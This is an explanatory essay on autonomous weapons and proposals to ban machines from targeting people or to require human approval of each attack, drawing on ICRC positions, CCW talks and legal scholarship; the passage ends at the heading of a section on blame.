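# Should machines be barred from targeting people? Autonomous weapons and the human-in-the-loop requirement

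## What an autonomous weapon is, and the three rules proposed for it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons existed before artificial intelligence and do not require it. A landmine is an autonomous weapon, since nobody chooses the person or vehicle that sets it off. So are warship guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive on.

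Armed forces mostly use these weapons against objects. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how the weapons usually target missiles, radars or warships in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, while an operator watches in real time. Landmines are the major exception. According to the paper, this pattern is under pressure as militaries invest in swarms, AI for targeting and weapons that search for a wider range of targets.

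States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for 13 years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The latest round ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Three proposals dominate the wider debate. The ban on targeting people would forbid designing or using an autonomous weapon to attack people directly. The human approval rule, also called a human-in-the-loop requirement, would require a person to approve each target before force is used. A performance standard would permit an autonomous weapon if tests show that it meets a set level of accuracy and lawful conduct, whether or not a person approves each attack.

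### One engagement, step by step

When a ship's gun like the US Navy's Phalanx is in automatic mode, an engagement runs roughly as follows, though the details vary between systems. The radar detects an echo. To classify it, software estimates what it can about the object, chiefly its speed, direction and apparent size, and compares those measurements with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. Here the profile might be "small, airborne and closing fast on the ship". If the readings fit, the software checks that the object is inside the permitted zone and that no one has pressed the hold-fire switch, and then the gun fires. The last action required of a sailor was setting the mode, perhaps hours earlier.

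Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, follows the same sequence. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) divides it into two stages. Radar first finds an object, and the system then uses facts such as the object's direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target.

People often say that the machine "decides" at this point. The ICRC dislikes the word because a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The objection is partly fair, since the software has only found a match. But the user's role has still changed. As the ICRC itself stresses, the user of such a weapon does not choose the particular person or object that will trigger a strike, and probably will not know which it will be, or exactly where and when the strike will happen.

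Much therefore depends on the profile, which is always a proxy for the thing the user wants to hit. It can use heat, shape, sound, weight, movement or a radar signature. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of one type of enemy submarine is unlikely to go off at a merchant ship. A profile for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have borrowed is much worse, even if the sensor works perfectly, because families fleeing the fighting may be driving the same trucks.

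Many sophisticated weapons fall outside the definition. A missile that steers itself to a tank is not autonomous in this sense if a soldier chose the tank first, and neither is a drone that only navigates by itself. The definition also excludes targeting support software, which finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the attack to people.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers use the term "loop" to describe the person's role. A person in the loop must act before each attack can happen. A person on the loop watches and can stop the weapon. When people are out of the loop, no one can intervene in time.

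The first boundary, between in the loop and on the loop, is fairly sharp. The operator is in the loop if the weapon does not fire unless the operator acts, and at best on the loop if it fires anyway.

No such test separates "on the loop" from "out of the loop". *Warfare* treats the difference as one of degree and gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. The commander who turned it on can also turn it off. In principle, this puts the commander on the loop, but only if the commander is watching, understands what the gun is about to do, and has time to reach the switch. Time is often the scarcest of these. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover six kilometres, which may be long enough for a trained operator to notice a mistake and cancel. Ten missiles arriving together, or one that first appears at 1,500 metres and leaves five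 seconds, may put the same operator at the same console out of the loop.

Official definitions mostly reflect this. The definition in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so long as they can select and engage targets without further input. The human approval rule therefore draws its line at the sharp boundary between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop. People who find that line too crude often ask for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how well a person must understand an attack and how much time and power they must have to intervene.

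### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, just as it binds anyone who uses a rifle. Most of the argument depends on four of its rules.

Distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire at a tank but not at the bus behind it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Objects can also change status. A hotel may become a military objective while troops sleep there, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, but it becomes a civilian building again once they leave, unless it serves another military purpose. Tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives "by nature", and their status rarely changes from one hour to the next.

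Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who could lawfully destroy a supply truck on an empty road may have to spare the same truck if it is parked outside a crowded clinic.

The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and limit harm to civilians. They must call the attack off if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. For example, a missile crew must cancel a strike if it learns that the supposed command post is a working school.

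The fourth rule protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. A rifleman who is a lawful target becomes protected as soon as he drops his weapon and raises his hands. Countries have not agreed on a single way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate.

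These duties fall on people, who must meet them earlier when the weapon is autonomous. A soldier with a rifle can judge a target at the moment of firing, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon over a valley for six hours must judge at the start whatever might match the target profile in the fifth hour. The ICRC therefore concludes that the user must ensure that every possible strike, across the whole area and period of operation, will be lawful, allowing for changes the user could reasonably foresee. It bases this partly on treating each attack as beginning at activation, and acknowledges that views on that point differ. A supervisor with a working off switch can correct some errors after activation, but nobody can if the weapon operates with no person in the loop.

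### Two questions at once

Much of the public argument treats two separate questions as one. The first is whether an autonomous weapon may attack people or only objects. Militaries call weapons directed at people "anti-personnel" and those directed at objects such as missiles, drones, radars or vehicles "anti-materiel". The second is whether a person or a machine picks the target. Together the two questions give four combinations, which the three proposed rules treat differently. "Allowed" in the table means only that the rule does not prohibit that combination; the law described above still applies to all four.

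| What is attacked, and who picks it | Ban on targeting people | Human approval rule | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, picked by a person (a drone pilot fires at a soldier) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A person, picked by a machine (a sentry gun fires at whoever crosses a line) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the weapon passes the tests |
| An object, picked by a person (an operator confirms a strike on a tank) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
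| An object, picked by a machine (a ship's gun shoots down a missile) | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if the weapon passes the tests |

The ban on targeting people and the human approval rule differ only in the bottom row. Applied without exceptions, the approval rule prohibits everything the ban does, as well as the automatic mode of a missile defence gun. Someone can therefore support the ban but reject the approval rule, which is roughly the ICRC's position. The ICRC would prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons outright, along with any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict. It would let machines select targets that are military objectives by nature, subject to limits on time, area and the presence of civilians, and with a human supervisor who can step in. It does not require a person to approve each strike on these targets. ICRC's *Machines should not make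 life and death decisions* (2026), published on the organisation's law blog on 3 December, again calls for the ban.

The word "directly" limits the ban to autonomous weapons whose target profile describes a human being. The ban would permit such a weapon to destroy a tank, because the profile describes a tank, even though the attack would probably kill the crew. Fighter jets and warships, which the ICRC also lists as military by nature, usually have people inside too.

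The opposite combination also has some support, at least in outline. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control was an important element in complying with humanitarian law. The delegate also saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and said that autonomous weapons had big advantages in reducing harm. This position falls well short of the human approval rule, because Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, and a supervisor with an off switch might well be enough. But a government could consistently go further and require human approval for every strike on a person while rejecting a permanent legal ban, perhaps because it expects the machines to improve.

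A performance standard is easier to combine with the other two rules than it appears from the table. A state could forbid machines to target people and still require rigorous tests for machines that target missiles. The standard competes with the other rules only when someone proposes a good test result as a substitute for the ban or for a person's approval.

### Why the definition is still in dispute

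On 4 September 2026 a group of governmental experts under the CCW adopted a shared description of lethal autonomous weapons; AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. The text covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by an operator. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. According to a UN transcript, he added that a weapon fits the description if its users specify only a category of targets and leave it to choose among them, but that a particular formation the users have identified themselves is a different case. A swarm sent against one identified column of vehicles could therefore fall outside the description, while the same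 swarm sent to find any tank in the district would be covered.

The consensus is weak. Türkiye joined it but stated for the record that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari pointed out that "capable" might cover separate sensors and computers merely because they could feed a strike, and that states might then have to legally review each one as part of a weapon. Lundgren and Wood also find the wording too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so a purely anti-materiel system can be "capable" of lethal results.

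A definition can also be too narrow. Britain's defence ministry once used the term only for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. A ban based on that definition would not have required Britain to give up any weapon it had or planned to develop.

Whether autonomous weapons are defined by capability or by use could determine what manufacturers may build under the ban on targeting people. Many drones could carry software for striking people unaided, along with a mode in which the operator approves every shot. If the definition depends on capability, such a drone is an autonomous weapon as soon as it is built, and a ban that covers design would forbid it. If it depends only on use, nobody breaks the rule until an operator switches out of the approval mode, which an outsider would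 find very hard to detect.

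## The case for never letting machines target people

The idea of a weapon that switches between modes dates to at least 2006, when John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Navy's surface warfare centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed it along with an early form of the ban on targeting people. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, Canning suggested giving armed robots a "Dial-a-Level" control. The machine would find and destroy enemy weapons by itself on one setting, and could attack people only on the other, under an operator's remote control. Canning's slogan was "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men".

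Canning hoped to make autonomous weapons easier to use. Militaries kept an operator in the firing loop of each armed robot to prevent accidental killings, but having an operator "welded" to every machine made large fleets slow and expensive. He thought robots that attacked only weapons might avoid enough of the political and legal objections to fire without an operator. Canning pointed to systems that already did this, including the Phalanx gun, the Patriot air defence missile in its automatic mode and the CAPTOR sea mine, which listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo. Each targeted the bow or the arrow "but not the archer", though people might still die as a "secondary consequence".

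Disarmament campaigners reached the same position for nearly the opposite reason. In its 2019 policy note *Targeting People*, Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, called for a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons. Maya Brehm, who wrote the note, added that this ban would not be enough, since many of the same objections apply to weapons aimed at objects. A German army paper had suggested a month earlier that banning lethal anti-personnel systems would prevent all the undesirable ones, but Brehm thought such a ban far too narrow.

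The ICRC (2021) then formally recommended the ban to states. Its wording has changed slightly since then. The 2021 version, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), covers weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". The ICRC's position paper of October 2025 recommends prohibiting those "designed or used to attack humans directly", though it also repeats the older phrase. The ICRC's June 2026 leaflet, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, uses the phrase "those that target humans directly". The newer wording is clearer. A missile that hits a tank also applies force to the crew, so the older phrase could be read to cover it.

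In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line and appealed for a binding treaty. They did not specify what the treaty should prohibit. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters that it should prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and weapons that directly target human beings (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*).

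Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, wants more than a ban on targeting people. Its research project, Automated Decision Research, also calls for a ban on any system that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and a duty to keep such control over all other systems.

The ban alone would not cover attacks in which a person picks the target, machine attacks on objects, or targeting support software. The ICRC would add further limits on what the ban still allows. Besides limits on time, area and the presence of civilians, it would cap the number of attacks a weapon can make and require a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism wherever a person cannot supervise the weapon and switch it off.

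### Why a person is a harder target than a missile

Many supporters of the ban appeal to human dignity, arguing that killing a person by algorithm is wrong even when the algorithm makes no mistake. The ICRC's legal argument does not depend on that idea. The ICRC reads the law as requiring users to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Someone who must judge that early can safely choose only targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until the weapon fires. Incoming missiles, for example, are military objectives when a sailor switches on a ship's gun and still are six hours later.

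Whether a person may be attacked depends on what they are doing, and sometimes on why. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them commits a crime but remains protected from attack. If the civilian steals them to help the enemy, the theft counts as taking part in the fighting, and soldiers may shoot for as long as it lasts. In cases of doubt, the law presumes that the person is a civilian. Combatants can also gain protection suddenly. "A combatant can surrender or be wounded", Gisel said in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, and civilians can walk into the area once the weapon is active.

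The ICRC therefore concludes that it is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that deploying large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise a surrendering or helpless enemy might, in some circumstances, amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

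Part of this argument concerns what sensors and software can recognise, and better machines could weaken that part. The rest concerns who must make the judgement. Even if a weapon could tell a wounded soldier from a crouching one, the ICRC would say that the commander had not assessed that particular soldier, and that the law assigns the assessment to people. A defender of the weapon could reply that the commander did assess the situation by choosing a machine known to hold its fire in such cases, much as a commander relies on a well-trained sentry. They disagree about whether a person may lawfully rely on a recognition that a machine will make later, a question that existing treaties do not settle.

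*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction, define these weapons too broadly and ignore how militaries are actually developing and using them. The principle forbids directing attacks at civilians and carrying out indiscriminate attacks. It does not require attackers never to hit the wrong person, so a soldier who fires at an enemy and hits a farmer by mistake has not necessarily broken it.

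The ICRC's argument is strongest in a town and weakest on a fortified strip that civilians left years ago. There, anyone walking towards the trench is very probably an enemy soldier, and the main doubt is whether the soldier is wounded or surrendering. Brehm anticipated this objection and argues that clearing a zone for the weapon gradually reverses the burden of proof. People inside the zone come under pressure to show that they are not targets, although the law requires the attacker to show that they are. This is a good answer for a border area where shepherds and refugees cross, but I doubt it would persuade an army holding a front line with no civilians.

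### Killing in large numbers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against these weapons since 2013, thinks that focusing on the risk of hitting the wrong people was a strategic mistake. His argument in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is about how many weapons a few people could launch. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of these quadcopters. Because none would need a human supervisor, a small group could release them all at once.

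On this view, the operator whom Canning saw as an expense is a safeguard. If every drone needs its own pilot, an attack with a million drones needs a million pilots, and few governments and no terrorist group could recruit that many. If drones need no pilots, the size of an attack is limited by how many drones the attacker can buy.

Greater accuracy makes this danger worse. Russell imagines a swarm programmed to kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or every member of an ethnic group, while leaving the buildings intact. An attacker could also move from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

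Russell calls the container scenario speculative, but says that all the component technologies existed by 2015 and would not have been difficult to combine. A harder objection to answer is that the massacre of a city's men is already among the gravest crimes in law, and a government prepared to commit it would be unlikely to obey a weapons treaty. Russell replies with the example of biological weapons. American scientists warned in the 1960s that such weapons would become a cheap means of mass killing for anyone, and President Nixon gave them up in 1969 because they would ultimately make the United States less safe. A treaty can keep factories from making a weapon and dealers from selling it, even if it cannot change the worst buyers' intentions. This is harder with drones because so many of their parts are ordinary commercial goods.

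The argument from numbers also supports a narrower rule than the full ban, since it hardly applies to a single sentry gun on a watchtower. In 2019 a group of supporters and opponents, including Russell, met at the physicist Max Tegmark's house and considered a compromise that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would ban small weapons that attack in swarms but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell considers the compromise better than nothing. But it would accept machines deciding whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons.

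### What armies would give up

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it is narrower than the alternatives. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre, 2024) calls attempts to ban all autonomous weapons "likely futile" because their military value is too great. But Scharre argues that the harm weapons that target people could do "far exceeds their military value". An algorithm would struggle to tell whether a person with a rifle is a combatant or a farmer guarding his land.

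The reasoning behind this comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), which examined attempts to restrict weapons from the medieval crossbow to cluster munitions. It found that states weigh how horrible a weapon seems against how useful it is, and that usefulness matters most. States have mostly given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, which are far more horrible. An agreement also needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, a way for states to comply, and a way to check that others are complying. It helps if only a few countries' consent is essential.

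Scharre's article does not estimate how much a ban on machines targeting people would weaken a military. The best argument that the effect would be small is probably that people move slowly. A missile may leave a defender only seconds to respond, whereas a soldier on foot needs more than a minute to cross 300 metres, which usually gives an operator time to look and decide.

The strongest evidence against a ban is jamming, which Scharre describes in the same article. Most drones in Ukraine are useless without a radio link to a pilot, so both armies jam the links and hunt the pilots. Scharre writes that autonomous drones are "so valuable" because they need no link. Russia and Ukraine both use small drones against soldiers, and software could make those drones autonomous. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* also lists operating without a constant link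 among the main attractions of autonomy for armed forces. Even *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), which argues for regulation, acknowledges that the military value of autonomy is hard to forgo.

The ban's definition considerably limits what an army would lose. A pilot who picks out a soldier while the link still works can let the drone lock on and finish the attack through the jamming, because a person has chosen the target. The army would lose the ability to send a drone beyond radio contact to look for soldiers by itself, or to leave a gun guarding a stretch of front with nobody at the controls. That may well be a small loss for a large army with plenty of operators, but it would be a larger one for a country that is short of soldiers and faces an enemy that has enough of them.

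"No machine may target a person" is almost as simple a rule as "no gas", but it still lets machines target objects. Scharre and Lamberth found that rules permitting a weapon in some circumstances and forbidding it in others tended to collapse in wartime, as early twentieth-century limits on submarines and on bombing cities did. A rule that lets a drone attack trucks but not the soldiers beside them is more like the limits on submarines than the ban on gas. The part of the ban that covers design therefore looks more likely to hold in wartime than the part that covers use.

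### Tanks, rifles, buildings and bystanders

Targeting a missile is easy to distinguish from targeting people, but most other targets have someone inside them, next to them or holding them.

The ban lets a machine attack a crewed tank. Supporters can defend this by pointing out that the tank's legal status is stable, and that a crew that climbs out and runs no longer matches the target profile, while an infantryman can't escape in this way. The number of tanks also limits the number of victims. These are reasonable answers to concerns about legal status and mass killing, but they don't answer the objection that a machine should not cause a human death. A study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cited in 2021, accepted that the ethical concerns could extend to inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings. A crew that tries to surrender from inside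 the tank is also no safer than a surrendering rifleman.

The rifle is a harder case, and it comes from Canning's own proposal for machines that recognise weapons in people's hands and destroy them. The robot would first warn the holder through a loudspeaker, perhaps use a painful but non-lethal beam, and then shoot at the gun. An enemy who kept firing would die, but could survive by letting go of the weapon. Although the machine would nominally target an object, its fire would hit almost anyone holding the rifle. Canning even quoted a US Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations troops could target the gun or the person holding it and that "legally there's no difference".

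Article 36 rejects the idea. Brehm wrote that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even in combination with clothing, gestures, height and location. That shows why the strike might be unlawful, but not that the ban covers it. The ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature begins with enemy weapons, and an army rifle surely counts. Read literally, the ban's wording could allow a drone that targets rifles.

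Supporters could close the gap by basing the ban on who will foreseeably die instead of what the target profile describes. But it would then also prohibit most autonomous attacks on crewed tanks, and militaries would have to give up far more. A better fix would be to treat anything a person wears or carries as part of the person. This would also prevent weapons from targeting people by detecting their phones or helmets. The line is somewhat arbitrary, though no more so than many that soldiers already follow, and negotiators would have to write it into the treaty.

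The ban has another weakness when the target is a building. A weapon programmed to strike a certain type of building does not, in the ordinary sense, have a human being as its target profile, even if forty people are asleep inside. The ICRC's second rule closes this gap by limiting machines to targets that are military by nature, which excludes a hotel full of troops. But a government that accepted the ban and refused the second rule could still let machines target the hotel, or pickup trucks and motorcycles, subject to the ordinary law of war.

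The ban also does not protect bystanders from attacks on objects. If a drone destroys a radar and kills a family walking past, it has not targeted the family, so the attack does not violate the ban. Proportionality still applies, but the drone's user had to weigh the harm without knowing who would be near the radar. Here too, the ICRC relies on a separate limit, which keeps the weapons out of places where civilians are present. Supporters who present the ban as protection for civilians are therefore promising more than it can deliver alone.

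### The landmine precedent

Supporters often compare the ban to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Mines are simple autonomous weapons, and states first tried to restrict them, in 1980 and again in 1996, when they agreed on fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could stay active. Most states then decided this was not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those outright, though anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC credits the treaty with vastly reducing the number of mine victims.

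Canning's slides inadvertently reveal a flaw in the comparison with mines. Canning used the contrast between the two kinds of mine to argue for targeting weapons rather than the people using them, but also wrote that the essential problem with anti-personnel mines was that they stay lethal for decades. A drone with a forty-minute battery does not pose that danger. It can also carry a far better sensor than a pressure plate, which reacts to a child's foot as readily as a soldier's. The mine treaty is good evidence that states can separate people from objects in law, but weaker evidence that every machine that targets people will cause the same harm as mines.

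Other precedents fit less well. States banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers because of the kind of injury they cause, but an autonomous gun that fires ordinary bullets causes the same injuries as any other gun.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. The five governments said that the threat had grown and that their forces needed every available means of defence. Ukraine, which cannot formally withdraw while it is at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations.

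These departures weaken the argument for a ban on targeting people where it was already weakest, on the military disadvantage of giving up such weapons. The five countries accepted the mine ban in quieter times and left it when they feared invasion by a neighbour that was not bound by it. An autonomous gun or drone that stops infantry without risking a defender would appeal to the same governments for the same reason. In Scharre and Lamberth's history, fear that the enemy will respond in kind keeps states to their promises, but it does little when the enemy is already using the weapon.

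Supporters can reply that the great majority of members stayed in the mine treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The five that left used the treaty's exit procedure openly. A ban can save many lives over 25 years even if it doesn't last forever. But leaving a drone treaty would be quicker in practice, since a country that has destroyed its mines must build or buy new ones, while a country with a large fleet of piloted drones might need only new software.

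The ICRC therefore puts more weight on acting early. Its favourite example is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before anyone had used such weapons widely. Scharre and Lamberth attribute that success partly to how little armies gave up, since they kept lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily and achieve much the same effect in battle. A drone that locks on to a soldier after a pilot has chosen him could be a similar substitute for weapons that choose human targets themselves.

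The case for acting early also depends on how far the use of these weapons has already gone. Larson reported in August 2026 that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. But there have been claims of autonomous attacks. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunted retreating fighters autonomously in Libya in 2020. Scharre mentions a Ukrainian company, Saker, which said in 2023 that its drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, though nobody had independently verified this.

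### Checking software that can change

A treaty would not end this kind of uncertainty. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that picks out soldiers by itself can have the same cameras, motors and explosives. Scharre and Lamberth point out that inspectors could find the software lawful and the owner could replace it after they left. An update can reach thousands of weapons far faster than a factory can build thousands of missiles, and weapons with Canning's dial would not even need an update.

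Watching a weapon attack would do little to show whether a person chose its target. A drone that flies through jamming and hits a soldier may have selected the soldier itself, or may have locked on to someone a pilot selected thirty seconds earlier, and the two look identical from the trench. Canning wanted robots to record their sensor data before and during every attack, as evidence in case an enemy tricked the robots into killing the wrong people. Such records could also show whether a pilot had picked the target, but the army accused of cheating would hold them, and it would have both the motive and the opportunity to alter them.

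Treaties can survive without formal inspections. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on gas had none. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states need some way to see whether their rivals are complying, and gas casualties are much easier to recognise than a violation in software. Future methods might monitor software continuously or build limits into the hardware, but inspectors cannot yet rely on either.

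Scharre and Lamberth suggest avoiding the problem by basing restrictions on weapon features that inspectors can see. States worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all armed small drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of trying to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a rule would be much easier to verify. But the narrower ban looked achievable because militaries would give up little by accepting it, and this one would take away the piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on.

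## The case for requiring a person to approve each attack

The human approval rule would not affect those piloted drones, because a pilot already picks every target. But it would also restrict missile defence guns, so its supporters have to explain what a person's approval adds even when the target is an object.

The case for requiring a person to approve each attack depends on what counts as approval. A weak rule requires only that someone press a button before the weapon can fire. A strong rule also requires that this person have time to examine the target, enough information to judge it, and the authority to refuse. An operator would satisfy the weak rule but not the strong one if they got a new target every ten seconds, saw each one as a blurred image in a red box, and had to justify every refusal to a superior.

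The weak form has some value. If each press covers one target, even an operator who never looks at the screen can approve only a limited number of attacks an hour, so Russell's million drones would still need a great many people. But the weak form does little to prevent mistakes, and most serious arguments for the rule assume the strong form.

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to specify the strong form of the requirement. Article 36 has promoted the phrase since 2013, and diplomats took it up partly because it was vague enough for governments that disagreed to accept. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that recur in its definitions. Operators need training and clear information, and they need the means and time to intervene. Testing must show that the weapon behaves predictably, and someone must be accountable at every stage from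 design to disposal. A weapon overseen by an attentive supervisor with an off switch might meet all four conditions, so a government can demand meaningful human control without demanding that a person approve each attack.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini offer a more exact version. They start from the premise that a person should catch errors that would otherwise kill civilians, be someone a court could fairly convict if the attack is a crime, and ensure that a moral agent makes any decision about human life. They then adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of five levels of control and say where each level would be acceptable.

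| Level of control | Where they would accept it |
|---|---|
| 1. A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere |
| 2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Anywhere |
| 3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning; people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
| 4. Software selects and attacks while a person watches and can stop it | Possibly for purely defensive weapons that attack objects |
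| 5. Software selects and attacks with no one involved after activation | Only where time and area are so limited that the choice of target is really the person's |

The first two levels are the default, and countries would have to agree on any exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. The human approval rule corresponds to level 3, so for most attacks this scheme is stricter than that rule. It would usually require a person to choose among targets, because people tend to accept whatever a machine proposes (automation bias). But it is more lenient about missile defence, where it might require only a supervisor with an off switch.

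### The duty to verify a target

The legal case for approval rests on one provision of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible" to check that their targets are military. Supporters of mandatory approval emphasise that this duty falls on people and concerns the actual person or object under attack.

Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a commander can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle on the screen is a rocket launcher or a lorry. An international appeals chamber took the same view when the defendant Dragomir Milošević tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. It held that the distinction between civilian and military had to be made case by case.

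Sari divides verification into four parts. Suppose a drone films a long vehicle under some trees:

- **Gathering information.** The attacker collects the drone's pictures and whatever else is known about the vehicle and the area.
- **Assessing reliability.** The attacker asks how clear and recent the pictures are, and whether the vehicle might be a decoy.
- **Legal characterisation.** The attacker decides whether a vehicle of this kind, in this situation, is a military objective that no other rule protects.
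- **Singling out the target.** The attacker confirms that the vehicle the missile is about to hit is the one in the pictures, and not a timber lorry that has since parked beside it.

An autonomous weapon takes over some of these parts. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air defences and dives on a match. Its operators do the legal characterisation before launch, when they decide which radars belong in the library, and the weapon does much of the rest. Sari also considers a weapon modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, sent to search for air defence vehicles and artillery. It would recognise them by learned features of their appearance, rank the targets it found and track the one it selected until impact. More can go wrong with this weapon, because a vehicle can look like artillery without being artillery, whereas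 the Harpy's target belongs to its category because it emits a hostile radar signal.

In both cases, the person who activates the weapon approves a category of target before any particular radar or vehicle has been singled out, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at activation. Nobody can complete the proportionality assessment then either, because the harm to bystanders depends on where the target turns out to be. This is a serious problem for the ICRC's position that users should judge every possible strike at the start. It seems to support requiring a person to approve each attack, because someone who approves the actual target can complete all four parts of the duty.

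But Sari does not endorse the rule. The ICRC says that legal determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Sari argues that if this is right, no autonomous weapon could be used lawfully, because part of the verification always happens after activation. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari prefers to read the Protocol as allowing a machine to do some of the verification, since it places the duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack without saying what means they must use to meet it.

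Supporters of approval can still rely on the words "everything feasible". Sari accepts that, other things being equal, the law requires a person's involvement if that person could feasibly check the target and would do so more reliably than the machine. An operator with a good video link to a parked truck and ten minutes to spare would have to check it, but a sailor with four seconds before a missile hits would not. Existing law therefore supports approval in many attacks on the ground, but only while people are better at the task and the delay does not do too much harm.

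The case is stronger when civilians are nearby. Sari describes three options for dealing with the likely harm to bystanders once a weapon has found a target. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person to assess, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk. Sari says AI cannot yet make such judgements well enough, and that a weapon that always broke off would be of little use in many places. The remaining option is to have a person make the assessment, although this slows the attack.

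The four parts also show why the weak form of the rule fails. An operator who sees only the words "rocket launcher, 94 per cent" cannot assess how reliable the information is, and can hardly tell whether the machine has picked the right vehicle. Approval can also become outdated. Norway's military manual requires attackers to identify a person again after losing sight of them. If a drone has locked on to a soldier its pilot chose, and the soldier runs behind a house, the approval does not cover whoever comes out on the other side.

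Diplomats have not settled whether a person must assess the legality of each attack. Under the June 2026 draft in the CCW talks, human judgement and control are necessary, but this does not imply constant direct control. The draft also calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean a person must make the assessment, or only be accountable for it.

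### Who can be blamed

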